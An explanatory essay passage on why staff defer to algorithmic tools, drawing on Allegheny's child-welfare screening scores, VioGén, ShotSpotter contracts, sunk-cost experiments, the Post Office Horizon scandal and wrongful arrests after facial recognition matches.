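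Since January 1, 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow stricter rules on how they decide what to cover, according to DLA Piper's *CMS issues FAQ to Medicare Advantage organizations on new utilization management requirements* (2024). They must judge medical need by the patient's individual circumstances and may not use an algorithm that ignores them. The agency that runs Medicare told Ross and Herman that insurers may still use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but cannot end coverage based on the prediction alone.

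The rule limits the grounds for a denial, but a target for case managers affects an earlier step, a case manager's decision about whether to ask for more days. A physician could then write a denial that cites only the patient's own condition, and an auditor who read it might find nothing wrong.

### Permission to leave a family alone

NaviHealth used approval rules as well as targets. Until November 2023, its frontline reviewers could not approve rehabilitation in a nursing home for most people who already lived in one. They had to send these requests to a physician, who almost always refused them, according to one current and one former employee. The company disputed this but said it did not know its own denial rates. It later let frontline staff approve such requests for patients who met Medicare's criteria.

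In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an approval rule pushes staff toward investigating. When someone phones the county to report that a child may be in danger, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has used government records to give most of these reports a risk score from 1 to 20. The score is based on predictions of whether each child will be removed from home and whether someone will report the child again.

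If any child's score for removal from home is 18 or higher, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". The screener can still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval. The screener needs no approval to investigate a family with a low score.

The county then discovered that its software had been miscalculating some scores. Database queries were returning zeros where a family had a record of, for example, earlier contact with the welfare system. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this accident to study what screeners did when the tool was wrong, since showing them false scores on purpose would have been unethical.

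The researchers recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the screener saw. They examined 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports, before and after the tool arrived | about 45% |
| Reports that qualified for the mandatory label, before the tool | 58% |
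| Reports that qualified for the label, after the tool | 71% |
| Reports that showed the label | 66% |
| Reports that showed the label by mistake | 57% |

Screeners overrode the mandatory label in 34% of the reports that showed it, and in 43% of those that showed it by mistake. The difference in override rates between correct and mistaken labels must be greater than nine points, because the 34% includes the mistaken labels. Supervisors evidently approved many overrides. Staff can therefore still exercise independent judgement under an approval rule, even when a mistaken override could leave a child in danger.

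Screeners also noticed many scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. When the glitch hid a report's mandatory label, they were about as likely to investigate as if the label had appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

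Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high. The approval rule does not seem to explain this, even though screeners needed permission to dismiss a high score but not to act on a low one. The clearest correction of inflated scores came in the highest band, where the rule applied. Below that band, screeners could ignore an inflated score without asking anybody, but they mostly did not treat those reports differently. They may have preferred to be cautious, because a needless investigation upsets a family but a missed case of abuse can end up in the news.

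### How far does the Allegheny result go?

The errors from the glitch were unusually easy to catch. Screeners could hear the caller's account and look up the family's real records, so they could see history that was missing from the score. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired afterwards would do as well. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones.

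In this study, a score is "wrong" if it differs from what the tool would have produced with correct data. The corrected score could still be a poor guide to whether a child was in danger, and a screener who investigated one of the 57% had not necessarily made a mistake.

The investigations' findings give some independent support for the screeners' judgement. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services in more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Across all investigations, the share leading to a new case rose from 18% before the tool was introduced to 21% afterwards, and the share ending without any services fell from 63% to 56%. Screeners were somewhat more often choosing families who needed help, but the number of children they missed is unknown because nobody investigated the reports they rejected.

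The tool, the label and the approval rule took effect at the same time, so the increase from 58% to 71% could be due to any of them. The study has no comparison group of screeners who saw the same scores but could override them freely. The researchers also do not report how often supervisors refused override requests, or how often screeners who disagreed went along without asking. Comparing reports with removal scores of 17 and 18, as Albright did at the cutoffs between Kentucky's risk levels, would come closer to isolating the effect of the label and the rule.

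US immigration officers also had supervisors who could reverse their decisions, and they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain someone. Allegheny's screeners overrode about a third of their mandatory labels. The requirement for approval can't explain that difference by itself. Staff's willingness to disagree may also depend on whether they expect their supervisor to listen or to overrule them.

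### An explanation for "no" but not for "yes"

Immigration officials at the UK Home Office use a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which sorts through migrants' records and recommends which case or enforcement action to consider next. Officials accept or reject each recommendation.

Officials using the UK Home Office's immigration tool reportedly have to do more work to reject a recommendation than to accept one. According to a Guardian report on the tool's training documents, cited by the British immigration-law information service EIN, officials who reject a recommendation must write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons, while those who accept one do not have to explain anything. PPC Land's *UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms* describes the same difference.

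These reports are not independent of one another, because they all rely on documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained through freedom of information requests. Still, the documents are the Home Office's own training materials, so they are good evidence of how it told staff to use the tool. Privacy International also found that officials have less time to change their decision after accepting the tool's recommendation than after rejecting it.

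According to a decision notice from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, the Home Office said that a member of staff considers every recommendation and that "there are no targets on levels of accept and rejects". It also said that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool and "provides recommendations only". If this is right, the arrangement is much milder than naviHealth's. But these statements don't contradict the reports about extra paperwork, because an official with no target for acceptances could still have to write more when she rejects a recommendation.

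Suppose an official handles 100 recommendations a day, and each rejection takes three minutes longer than an acceptance. If she thinks 20 are wrong, rejecting those 20 will take her an extra hour. With a backlog of cases, she may accept some of them because she is short of time, even though she doesn't fear blame and the algorithm hasn't persuaded her.

Nobody has shown how often this happens. In August 2025, Privacy International asked the ICO to investigate IPIC and a second tool, which reviews the electronic tagging of migrants. According to the group's statement about its complaint, lawyers for migrants say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording reasons. That fits the reported rules, but an acceptance with no recorded reason could still be correct. The group's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* concerns whether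 processing migrants' data on this scale is lawful, so it would not need to measure how many decisions were wrong.

A department can have good reason to ask officials why they rejected a recommendation, since explanations discourage careless rejections and can help developers find faults in the tool. But careless acceptances matter too, because an accepted recommendation can lead to action against a migrant. A record of why officials agreed would make those decisions easier to check later.

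Kentucky's judges overrode the bail recommendation most of the time, even though a similar rule required them to explain why. Two words were enough to meet the requirement, and the judges did not answer to a manager with a backlog. The burden of an explanation probably depends on how long it takes and who reads it.

### Spanish police and the VioGén score

Police in Spain rarely challenged the assessments made by VioGén, a system that rates the risk of repeated domestic violence, according to a New York Times finding relayed in Spain in English's *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025). An officer asks the victim a series of questions and enters her answers, and the software rates her risk on a scale that runs up to "extreme". That rating determines how much protection she gets. Spain's two national police forces and hundreds of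 local ones use the system, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

In 2022, VioGén, the software police used to assess risk, rated Lobna Hemid in Madrid as low risk after her husband had attacked her. The police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. He killed her seven weeks later. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, describes the software as so embedded in police work that it is hard to tell where its recommendations end and human decisions begin. The article also credits the system with reducing repeat attacks overall.

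A penalty for disagreeing is only one possible reason that Spanish officers rarely override VioGén's ratings. They may usually think the rating is right, lack the time to question it, or fear that an attack will follow if they lower it. They may also have little other information to check it against. Allegheny's screeners could consult records that the faulty scores had left out, whereas VioGén calculates its rating from answers the officer has just typed in.

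Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) cites Interior Ministry figures, reported by the New York Times, showing that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. Since 2007, at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner after an assessment. These figures are grave, but they don't measure how often police made the wrong decision, because some women rated at low risk would come to harm even if every rating were as accurate as possible. Finding out whether officers' deference to the ratings made things worse would require knowing which ratings they privately doubted and whether more protection would have prevented an attack.

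That would require internal police records. According to *Eticas Audit of VioGen* (2024), the Eticas Foundation offered to audit VioGén from the inside, but the offer came to nothing, so it carried out an external audit with an organisation that works with survivors of domestic violence. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025, after questions about how well it worked, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

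### What does an override cost?

| Arrangement | Cost of an override | What is known about errors |
|---|---|---|
| NaviHealth's target | Extra days count against the case manager's figures, with reported discipline for missing the target | Some denials were reversed on appeal, but nobody has measured the target's effect |
| Allegheny's approval rule | The screener has to get a supervisor's consent | Screeners overrode mistaken labels more often, but the rule's own effect is unknown |
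| The Home Office's paperwork | The official reportedly has to write an explanation and tick boxes | Unknown |

An approval rule can, in principle, make bad overrides harder than good ones, because a supervisor who looks at the family's records can agree with a screener who has spotted a mistake and turn down one who has not. But a busy supervisor could approve or refuse every request. Requiring staff to fill in a form does less to separate good overrides from bad ones, although a good reason is probably easier to write down than a bad one.

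NaviHealth's target counted justified and unjustified days the same way. It also made each override depend on earlier ones, because a case manager who had already supported several long stays had less room to support another, even if that patient was the sickest on her list. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, could ask for approval in one case without using up their chance to ask in the next.

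## Does money already spent on a system change how staff treat its output?

Buying a system does not impose a rule on staff, unlike NaviHealth's target for its case managers or Allegheny County's requirement that call screeners ask a supervisor. Chicago agreed to pay $33 million for three years of a gunshot detection system, but the officers who answered its alerts had not signed the contract and could not recover any of the money by believing an alert. If the price affected their decisions, it was probably through someone else, such as a police chief who wanted the system to look useful.

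Psychologists have good evidence that people keep putting money into a failing project because they have already spent money on it, but there is much less evidence that an employer's spending makes staff trust a tool's output.

### The sunk-cost experiments

The sunk-cost effect is a greater tendency to continue something after investing money, time or effort in it. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested it by selling season tickets at a university theatre at three randomly assigned prices. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full $15 used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those with a $2 discount and 3.29 for those with a $7 discount. Once they had their tickets, everyone faced the same choice between a play and an evening at home, so the price should not have mattered. Over the last five plays, the groups no longer differed significantly.

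The experiment had usable data from only 54 buyers, and oddly, a $2 discount reduced attendance as much as a $7 one. The researchers' questionnaires produced much bigger differences. In one, students imagined running a company that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and more economical plane. The students had to decide whether to spend the last of the research budget on finishing their own. Other students considered the same plane before the company had spent anything on it.

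| Whose company it was | Would go ahead after spending $10 million | Would go ahead with nothing spent |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 85% | 17% |
| Somebody else's | 64% | 5% |

The effect was weaker when the students had no part in the original decision, but it was still large. This mildly supports the idea that sunk costs can influence people who inherit a system. But the students were deciding whether a company should spend more money, which a patrol officer never has to decide.

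Some of the students who chose to finish the plane may also have been sensible, because another $1 million would have bought them a $10 million plane. Arkes and Blumer never offered that deal to students who had spent nothing. Similarly, a police department that has already installed its sensors can pay less to continue than it would to start, so a renewal is not in itself a sign of the sunk-cost effect.

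Students whose imaginary company had spent the $10 million were also more optimistic about the plane. They put its chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% among the others. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led people to continue or the decision to continue made them optimistic. The difference is small, but a leader who has come to think better of a system will recommend it sincerely, and staff may find that more persuasive than an order.

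Escalation of commitment is the related tendency to put more into a course of action after it has gone badly. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, which Arkes and Blumer describe, business students who felt responsible for an earlier investment put more money into it if it had failed than if it had succeeded. One remedy is to have somebody else decide whether to continue. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this remedy in a working organisation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* and found conditional support.

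### Do people listen more to advice they have paid for?

Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, came closer to how people treat a system's output. Participants guessed the dates of events in American history, then guessed again after seeing another participant's answer. They knew this adviser was no better informed than they were. Gino measured how far each person moved toward the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. Someone who first guessed 1950, saw 1970 and settled on 1960 would score 0.5.

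| How people got the advice | Weight on free advice | Weight on paid advice |
|---|---|---|
| They chose whether to buy it for $4 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Everyone received it, and paid $4 for one set | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| They asked for it, and a coin toss decided whether they paid $1 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| They asked for it, and a coin toss decided whether they paid $2 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The design's main strength is that everyone in the comparison had asked for the advice, and a coin toss decided who paid for it. Without the coin toss, those who paid might have used the advice more simply because they needed it more. People might also use expensive advice more because they assume it is better, which would not be a sunk-cost effect. Gino therefore asked participants how accurate they thought the advice was, and found that their ratings did not explain how much they used it.

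She also argued that people gave more weight to $2 advice than to $1 advice because they had more spending to justify. This is less convincing, because people in the $2 group who won the coin toss and paid nothing also gave the advice more weight than those in the $1 group who paid nothing (0.47 against 0.38). People willing to risk $2 may already have wanted the advice more.

Listening more to advice after paying for it is not necessarily a mistake. If two guesses are equally good and their errors are independent, it is best to give them equal weight. Based on the averages in the table, paying in the second experiment moved people from giving the advice slightly too little weight to giving it slightly too much. This would raise their average squared error by only about 3%, compared with about 19% in the first experiment.

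The data also warrant caution. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors, a project that records where the data in her papers came from, has no statement from her on its page for this paper (Many Co-Authors' *Living #136*). This does not show that the 2008 results are wrong, but they come from a single researcher, and an independent replication would be much more useful than further argument about them.

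Even if Gino's results are sound, the participants paid out of their own earnings, so the results may not apply to staff whose employer paid. No published experiment appears to have given staff the same AI tool, told some that their employer had paid a large sum for it and others that it was free, and compared how often each group followed its advice. Such an experiment would be cheap to run, but it would have to separate the effect of sunk costs from the effect of believing that expensive tools are better.

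### How often did gunshot alerts lead to evidence?

ShotSpotter, owned by the California company SoundThinking, uses microphones placed around a city to detect gunfire. An algorithm flags suspicious sounds, and a company employee listens to the recording and decides, ideally within 60 seconds, whether to alert the police. Auditors in Chicago and New York examined what officers found when they arrived.

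| | Chicago | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Period examined | January 2020 to May 2021 | Eight months in 2022 and 2023 |
| Alerts that led to evidence | 9.1% of 50,176, for a gun crime | 8% to 20% a month, for a shooting |
| Money involved | $33 million for the first three years | $45.4 million paid by June 2023 |
| What happened to the contract | The city extended it before the audit, and the mayor later ended it | The police sought to renew it after the audit |

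The Chicago figures come from the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), and the New York figures from the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*. The two cities' percentages are not directly comparable because New York counted a shooting as confirmed if somebody had also called 911, while Chicago's auditors looked for case reports of likely gun crimes. About a sixth of Chicago's alerts had no recorded outcome, and excluding those raises its figure to 10.9%.

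Neither percentage is an accuracy rate, because people can fire a gun and leave before the police arrive, without hitting anyone or dropping a casing that an officer finds. In June 2023, New York police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, dismissed 47 as unfounded, and could not tell whether the other 771 were shootings, so the share of false alarms that month could have been anywhere from 5% to 87%. Deputy Inspector General Deborah Witzburg made this distinction in the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021), describing the office's study as "not about technological accuracy, it's about operational value."

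The company replied that the New York audit focused on the wrong metrics, according to Smart Cities Dive. The New York Police Department (NYPD) also rejected confirmed shootings as a measure and argued that ShotSpotter gets officers to victims faster. The auditors found that officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute and 38 seconds sooner than outdoor shootings reported to 911. Public data had suggested a difference of five minutes. The NYPD answered that the real advantage is greater because people hesitate before they call. This is a reasonable point, and nobody called 911 for 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings. The system may be most useful in those cases.

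### A contract that did not count false alarms

The NYPD did have a performance target. When it renewed the contract in 2021, it required ShotSpotter to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covered, and used this formula:

alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noise)

A false alarm counts as an alert sent, so it raises the score. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, which gave it a score of 78%. If it had sent another 165 alerts that month, all for fireworks, its score would have been 270/300, or 90%. There is no evidence that the company did anything like this. But it could lose two weeks' fees for an area if it missed too many shootings, while false alarms carried no financial penalty.

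A police chief who relied on this score would have seen that the system met its target in every borough except Manhattan in 2022. She could have concluded that it was working without being defensive about the money spent on it. The department did not calculate the share of alerts that officers confirmed or track how long they spent on the rest. The auditors estimated that time at about 427 hours in June 2023, counting one officer per alert.

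### Did money already spent drive the renewals?

In Chicago, the police asked for an extension in November 2020, nine months before the contract was due to end, and the city granted it in December. The inspector general published the audit in August 2021, so the police could not have ignored its findings when they asked for the extension. They did, however, commit to two more years before anyone outside the department had examined these outcomes for the city.

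New York is a better example of escalation. The comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, recommended that the NYPD evaluate the system properly before renewing the contract in December 2024. The NYPD refused, saying it was "not feasible to conduct an evaluation prior to the contract renewal period". The auditors pointed out that almost six months remained. In February 2025, the comptroller sent the renewal back because it broke procurement rules, for example by adding an option for an extra year. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) makes clear that the audit played no part in that decision.

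The NYPD justified renewing ShotSpotter by warning that losing it might endanger the public and its officers. The department may have sincerely believed this, been defending an expensive purchase, or both. Fear of blame would also be a reason to renew, since a victim found too late would attract more attention than officers' wasted hours.

Phoenix made a similar choice in December 2026, when its council voted 8–1 to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on FireFLY, another company's system. The city already owned 291 sensors and paid for a subscription to use them. A police commander cited an internal evaluation in which response times in the targeted areas fell from 18 minutes to 12, but admitted that too much had changed to credit FireFLY with the fall in crime there. Buchanan (2026), in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, also cites a 2026 review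 that found no consistent reduction in crime from gunshot detection, though the research mostly concerns ShotSpotter.

Chicago eventually gave up ShotSpotter. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who took office in 2023, shut it off in 2024 against the wishes of his police superintendent and two-thirds of the City Council (Hecke, 2026, *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection 'pilot'*). Johnson had not bought the system, so his decision fits Staw's finding about responsibility, but a new mayor has many other reasons to drop a predecessor's policy.

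Later events are harder to explain by sunk costs. In October 2026, Johnson's administration announced a trial of a new system in six police districts (WTTW News, *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System*, 2026). Voters then overwhelmingly backed the return of gunshot detection in a referendum (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). Lum (2026) reports in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* that on November 18 the council gave the city's procurement chief 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay. Many Chicagoans apparently just want the service, since the old contract had ended long before and buying a replacement could not recover the money spent on it.

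### What officers did with the alerts

Chicago police officers had little chance to ignore an alert, because the rules called for an immediate dispatch. They had much more discretion over whom to stop when they arrived, and whom to stop on days without an alert.

The inspector general could match only 1,056 of the 50,176 alerts to a documented stop. Officers patted somebody down after 825 of those alerts and recovered a gun after 152. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't match any particular alert. The auditors read 72 of these reports and found 10 in which officers cited the general frequency of alerts in the area as a reason to stop someone or pat them down. One officer described patrolling an area "known for its high volume of Shot Spotter notifications". The auditors could identify an arrest in only one of the 10 cases.

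This is a worrying use of the output, because an alert that turned up nothing still added to the neighborhood's reputation. A resident could then be searched partly because firecrackers had set off earlier alerts. The inspector general concluded that the technology had changed how some officers perceive and treat people in these areas. Still, 10 reports can't show how common the practice was, and officers without ShotSpotter might have made the same stops and written "high-crime area" instead. There is also nothing connecting these stops to the price of the system, since officers would have had the same list of past alerts if the city had received it for free.

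### How a purchase could reach an officer who did not make it

Spending on a system affects how staff treat its output most directly through the procedures that the organisation builds around it. Chicago put alerts on officers' phones and had analysts in district offices watch for them and request a dispatch. An officer who thinks the alerts are mostly useless still has to drive to each one. She has to go because of the dispatch rule, which the city could change without cancelling the contract for the alerts.

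Buying a system can also weaken the old way of working. The Chicago report cites a 2020 study of St. Louis, where 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30% after the city installed ShotSpotter, while police responses to reported gunshots rose by 80% overall. Perhaps residents assumed that the sensors had already alerted the police. If so, residents would have lost the habit of calling by the time the city wanted to stop using the system, and leaders would have a good reason to keep it apart from the money already spent.

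Leaders who have to justify a contract may also praise the system to their staff or discourage complaints about it. People who blame sunk costs usually have this explanation in mind, but it has the least evidence. Neither city's auditors tried to find out whether commanders pressed officers to treat alerts as reliable. Leaders may promote a system for other reasons, and staff may not be able to tell the difference. Amazon, for example, had a commercial interest in the coding tool it promoted to its engineers.

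### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office defended its Horizon system against the people who had to use it. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied and the Post Office began installing in branches in 1999, was accounting software, not AI. When it showed that money was missing, the Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible. Many covered the supposed losses from their own savings, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. In 2019, a High Court judge ruled that faults in the software could create false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash hundreds of the convictions.

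Sub-postmasters who disputed Horizon's figures were in a far worse position than a nurse who doubts an alert, because the Post Office could treat those figures as evidence of theft. The Post Office had spent heavily on Horizon, but it is hard to say how much that influenced its response to these disputes, because it also depended on the system to run thousands of branches. After the first convictions, it could not admit that the software was unreliable without casting doubt on every case it had already won.

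## Why do police arrest people on a match that their own rules call only a lead?

The British Post Office treated Horizon's figures as evidence of theft. Many American police departments, by contrast, have policies that treat a facial recognition match only as an investigative lead, which is a reason to look into someone but not to arrest him. Detectives have nevertheless arrested people with little other evidence, including some who were hundreds of miles from the crime.

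Institutional pressure to follow AI does not easily explain these arrests. NaviHealth's case managers had a target that rewarded them for matching the algorithm's projections, but the rules for detectives encourage them to doubt the output. If pressure explains the arrests, it must come from other parts of the job.

### What does a search return?

A detective uploads a picture of an unknown person (the probe image), often a still from a security camera. The software compares that face with every face in a database, such as a collection of mug shots, and returns a list of the most similar ones, usually in ranked order. The list is not an identification or a recommendation to arrest anyone.

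Unless the software applies a minimum score, it returns the closest faces even when the culprit's photo is not in the database. Brooke Lima, a public defender in St. Louis, described the software to a reporter as "a search engine that is determined to give you a result". A bigger database also contains better lookalikes. If one person in 50,000 resembles the culprit closely enough to fool someone comparing photos, a database of 250,000 mug shots, about the size of St. Louis's, would contain around five such people.

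A person then has to choose from the list. In Detroit's case against Robert Williams, a trained state examiner wrongly picked him out of hundreds of photos and later explained in a deposition what she had "loved" about his facial hair, lips and cheeks. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), which recounts both cases, reports that the software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos. But nobody has independently tested it as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing among the candidates.

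### Why a witness who picks a lookalike confirms very little

Lima's client was Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four. Two men had beaten a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis, and the only picture of one attacker showed his face partly covered by a hood and a surgical mask. A search using that picture returned several people, including Gatlin. Eight months later, officers showed Feldman six photos, although a brain injury had left him with almost no memory of the attack.

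Feldman put Gatlin's photo in the discard pile and pointed to another man. The detectives did not accept this at once, and Feldman became unsure. One of them encouraged him to imagine both men in a stocking cap. Feldman then chose Gatlin, and the detective said, "Okay!" Police had no other evidence when they filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. Prosecutors dropped the charges after a judge watched the video of the line-up and threw out the identification.

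That line-up was badly run, but a careful one can fail too. Suppose police think there is a 25% chance that their suspect is guilty, and the witness would pick the real culprit 80% of the time. If police found the suspect through a fingerprint, an innocent man would have no special resemblance to the culprit, and the witness might pick him only 5% of the time. A pick would then raise the chance of guilt to 84%. If they found him through facial recognition, an innocent suspect would be a lookalike, and the witness might pick him 70% of the time. A pick would then raise the chance of guilt to only about 28%.

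The witness in this example is equally sincere both times, but her choice adds little after a facial recognition search because the search selected the suspect for the same resemblance she is responding to. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told The Washington Post that police may in effect "trick" a witness this way without realizing it. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups. The same problem arises when a detective compares the two photos himself.

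### How a match loses its label

A judge who knows that a suspect's name came from a facial recognition search can ask what other evidence the police have. But warrant applications often don't mention the search. The complaint against Gatlin stated only that he "has been identified".

In a Cleveland murder case, facial recognition software returned several possible matches, including Qeyeon Tolbert, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a brief from an association of defense lawyers, argues that the detective had been warned that the result was only a lead. He nevertheless told the judge in his affidavit that police had "received an identification" from a "Fusion center", an office that shares information between agencies. A trial judge threw out the evidence from the search of Tolbert's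 home and compared the match to an anonymous informant's tip. Tolbert may still be guilty, since police say they found the murder weapon there, but his case shows how a judge can approve a search when police present a match as an identification.

Maryland police mistook Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, for a fraud suspect. The Daily Record's *‘That wasn’t me’* traces how the match reached three police departments in the state. A bank investigator posted pictures of the suspect to an online network, and someone replied with Williams's name. The investigator told the first department that the reply "suggested, using facial recognition software" that she was the suspect. About a week later, he told the other two that the woman in the pictures "was recognized" as Williams, without mentioning the software.

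All three departments charged Williams after comparing photos. Their apparent agreement came from one anonymous search result and three officers looking at the same face. Williams also had old convictions for check fraud, which made the match seem more plausible. When she protested that she had never been to the state, an officer told her she was not telling the truth. She spent six months in jail.

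### What The Washington Post found

The Washington Post identified 75 departments that used facial recognition. Forty of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, but the records from 17 lacked the detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. The other 23 included 15 departments, in 12 states, that had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

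Fifteen of the 23 departments made at least one arrest without corroborating the match, but that figure doesn't show what share of arrests were made this way. The sample included only departments that kept detailed records and agreed to share them, so it was not random. Still, it shows that the practice was not confined to a few unusual places.

Eight people were then known to have been victims of wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches, and police could probably have ruled out most of them with basic checks:

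- Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, unlike the man in the picture.
- Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the suspect was not.
- In Nijeer Parks's case, DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another man.
- Jason Vernau had cashed a legitimate $1,500 check at a Miami bank on the day that someone else cashed a fraudulent one for $36,000.

The match correctly identified Vernau as the man in the video, but the bank's investigator had sent police the wrong clip. Vernau's lawyer says police never checked the clip's time against the transaction. More accurate software would not have helped him, because a correct match shows only that someone was there. In 2024, the year of his arrest, Miami's assistant police chief told Congress that the department treats a match "like an anonymous tip", according to EFF, a digital rights group that wants to ban police use of the technology.

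### How many wrongful arrests are there now?

The ACLU's April 2026 list, by Yu and Wessler, names 14 people. In June, ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* put the total at 15. The April list omits a Kentucky man named Alain Vizcay Osorio. It also omits Vernau, presumably because the software was right about his face. In September, Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reported another case, that of a 38-year-old in Jacksonville whom she calls "Nick". Adding these three to the 14 makes at least 17.

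We can't calculate an error rate from the 17 wrongful arrests, because nobody knows how many arrests have followed a match. Seventeen would be 1.7% of 1,000 arrests but only 0.017% of 100,000. Clearview AI, a leading maker of the software, has told investors that 3,100 police departments use it, but most departments don't have to report their searches and few keep records.

The count of 17 is also a minimum. Only seven states explicitly require the authorities to disclose that they used facial recognition, and Kimberlee Williams did not learn about the search for years. An innocent person who pleaded guilty to get out of jail might never be counted.

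We also don't know whether detectives would have made fewer mistakes without the software. Eyewitnesses were sending innocent people to prison long before it existed, and 986 exonerations since 1989 have involved a mistaken witness. Police can use facial recognition and still do the rest of the investigation. After the attack on the US Capitol, federal investigators used it but also gathered phone locations and social media posts.

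### Alain Vizcay Osorio and the Florence detective

Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the Florence Police Department, concluded that Osorio had tried to cash a fraudulent check at a Kentucky bank. He obtained a warrant, and Osorio went to jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank at the time. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the lawsuit that followed.

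Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. His complaint alleges that Kilmer relied solely on a facial recognition match, although department policy treats matches only as leads and does not let officers identify someone from a match alone. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He also argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of "clearly established law".

This argument invokes qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they broke a legal rule that was already well settled. It especially helps officers who use new technology, because courts may not have ruled on that technology yet. Breaking a department's policy does not by itself remove the immunity, since a policy is not a constitutional rule.

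In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith let the case proceed and refused Kilmer immunity at this stage. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. (Strictly speaking, a search only returns similar faces, so a person has to draw the conclusion.)

A warrant usually helps an officer because it means that a judge approved the arrest. Meredith found "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have got one if he had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. If that is right, a full explanation in the application could have kept Osorio out of jail without further investigation.

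The ruling does not establish that Kilmer relied on the match alone. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case this early assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, and Kilmer may later produce evidence that he did more.

The Washington Post's investigation had already found four cases in Florence in which police arrested people without corroborating a match. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still pending in January 2025. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended the practice, writing that "we have to allow officers to use common sense". A Florence detective who knew Kelly's view could reasonably have doubted that anybody would enforce the written policy. But no public account shows what Kilmer knew or why he allegedly stopped at the match. There is also no public information about his caseload, and no sign that a supervisor hurried him.

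### Two departments with the same match

In spring 2025, a woman used a fake US Army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighboring West Fargo ran a search that pointed to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, and shared the result with Fargo police at their request. West Fargo police told MPR News (2026) that their detectives did not forward any charges over the incident in their own city because they lacked enough evidence to charge anyone.

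According to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*, a Fargo police detective wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect's facial features, body type and hairstyle, but nobody from the department contacted her before her arrest. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July. She got out on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee.

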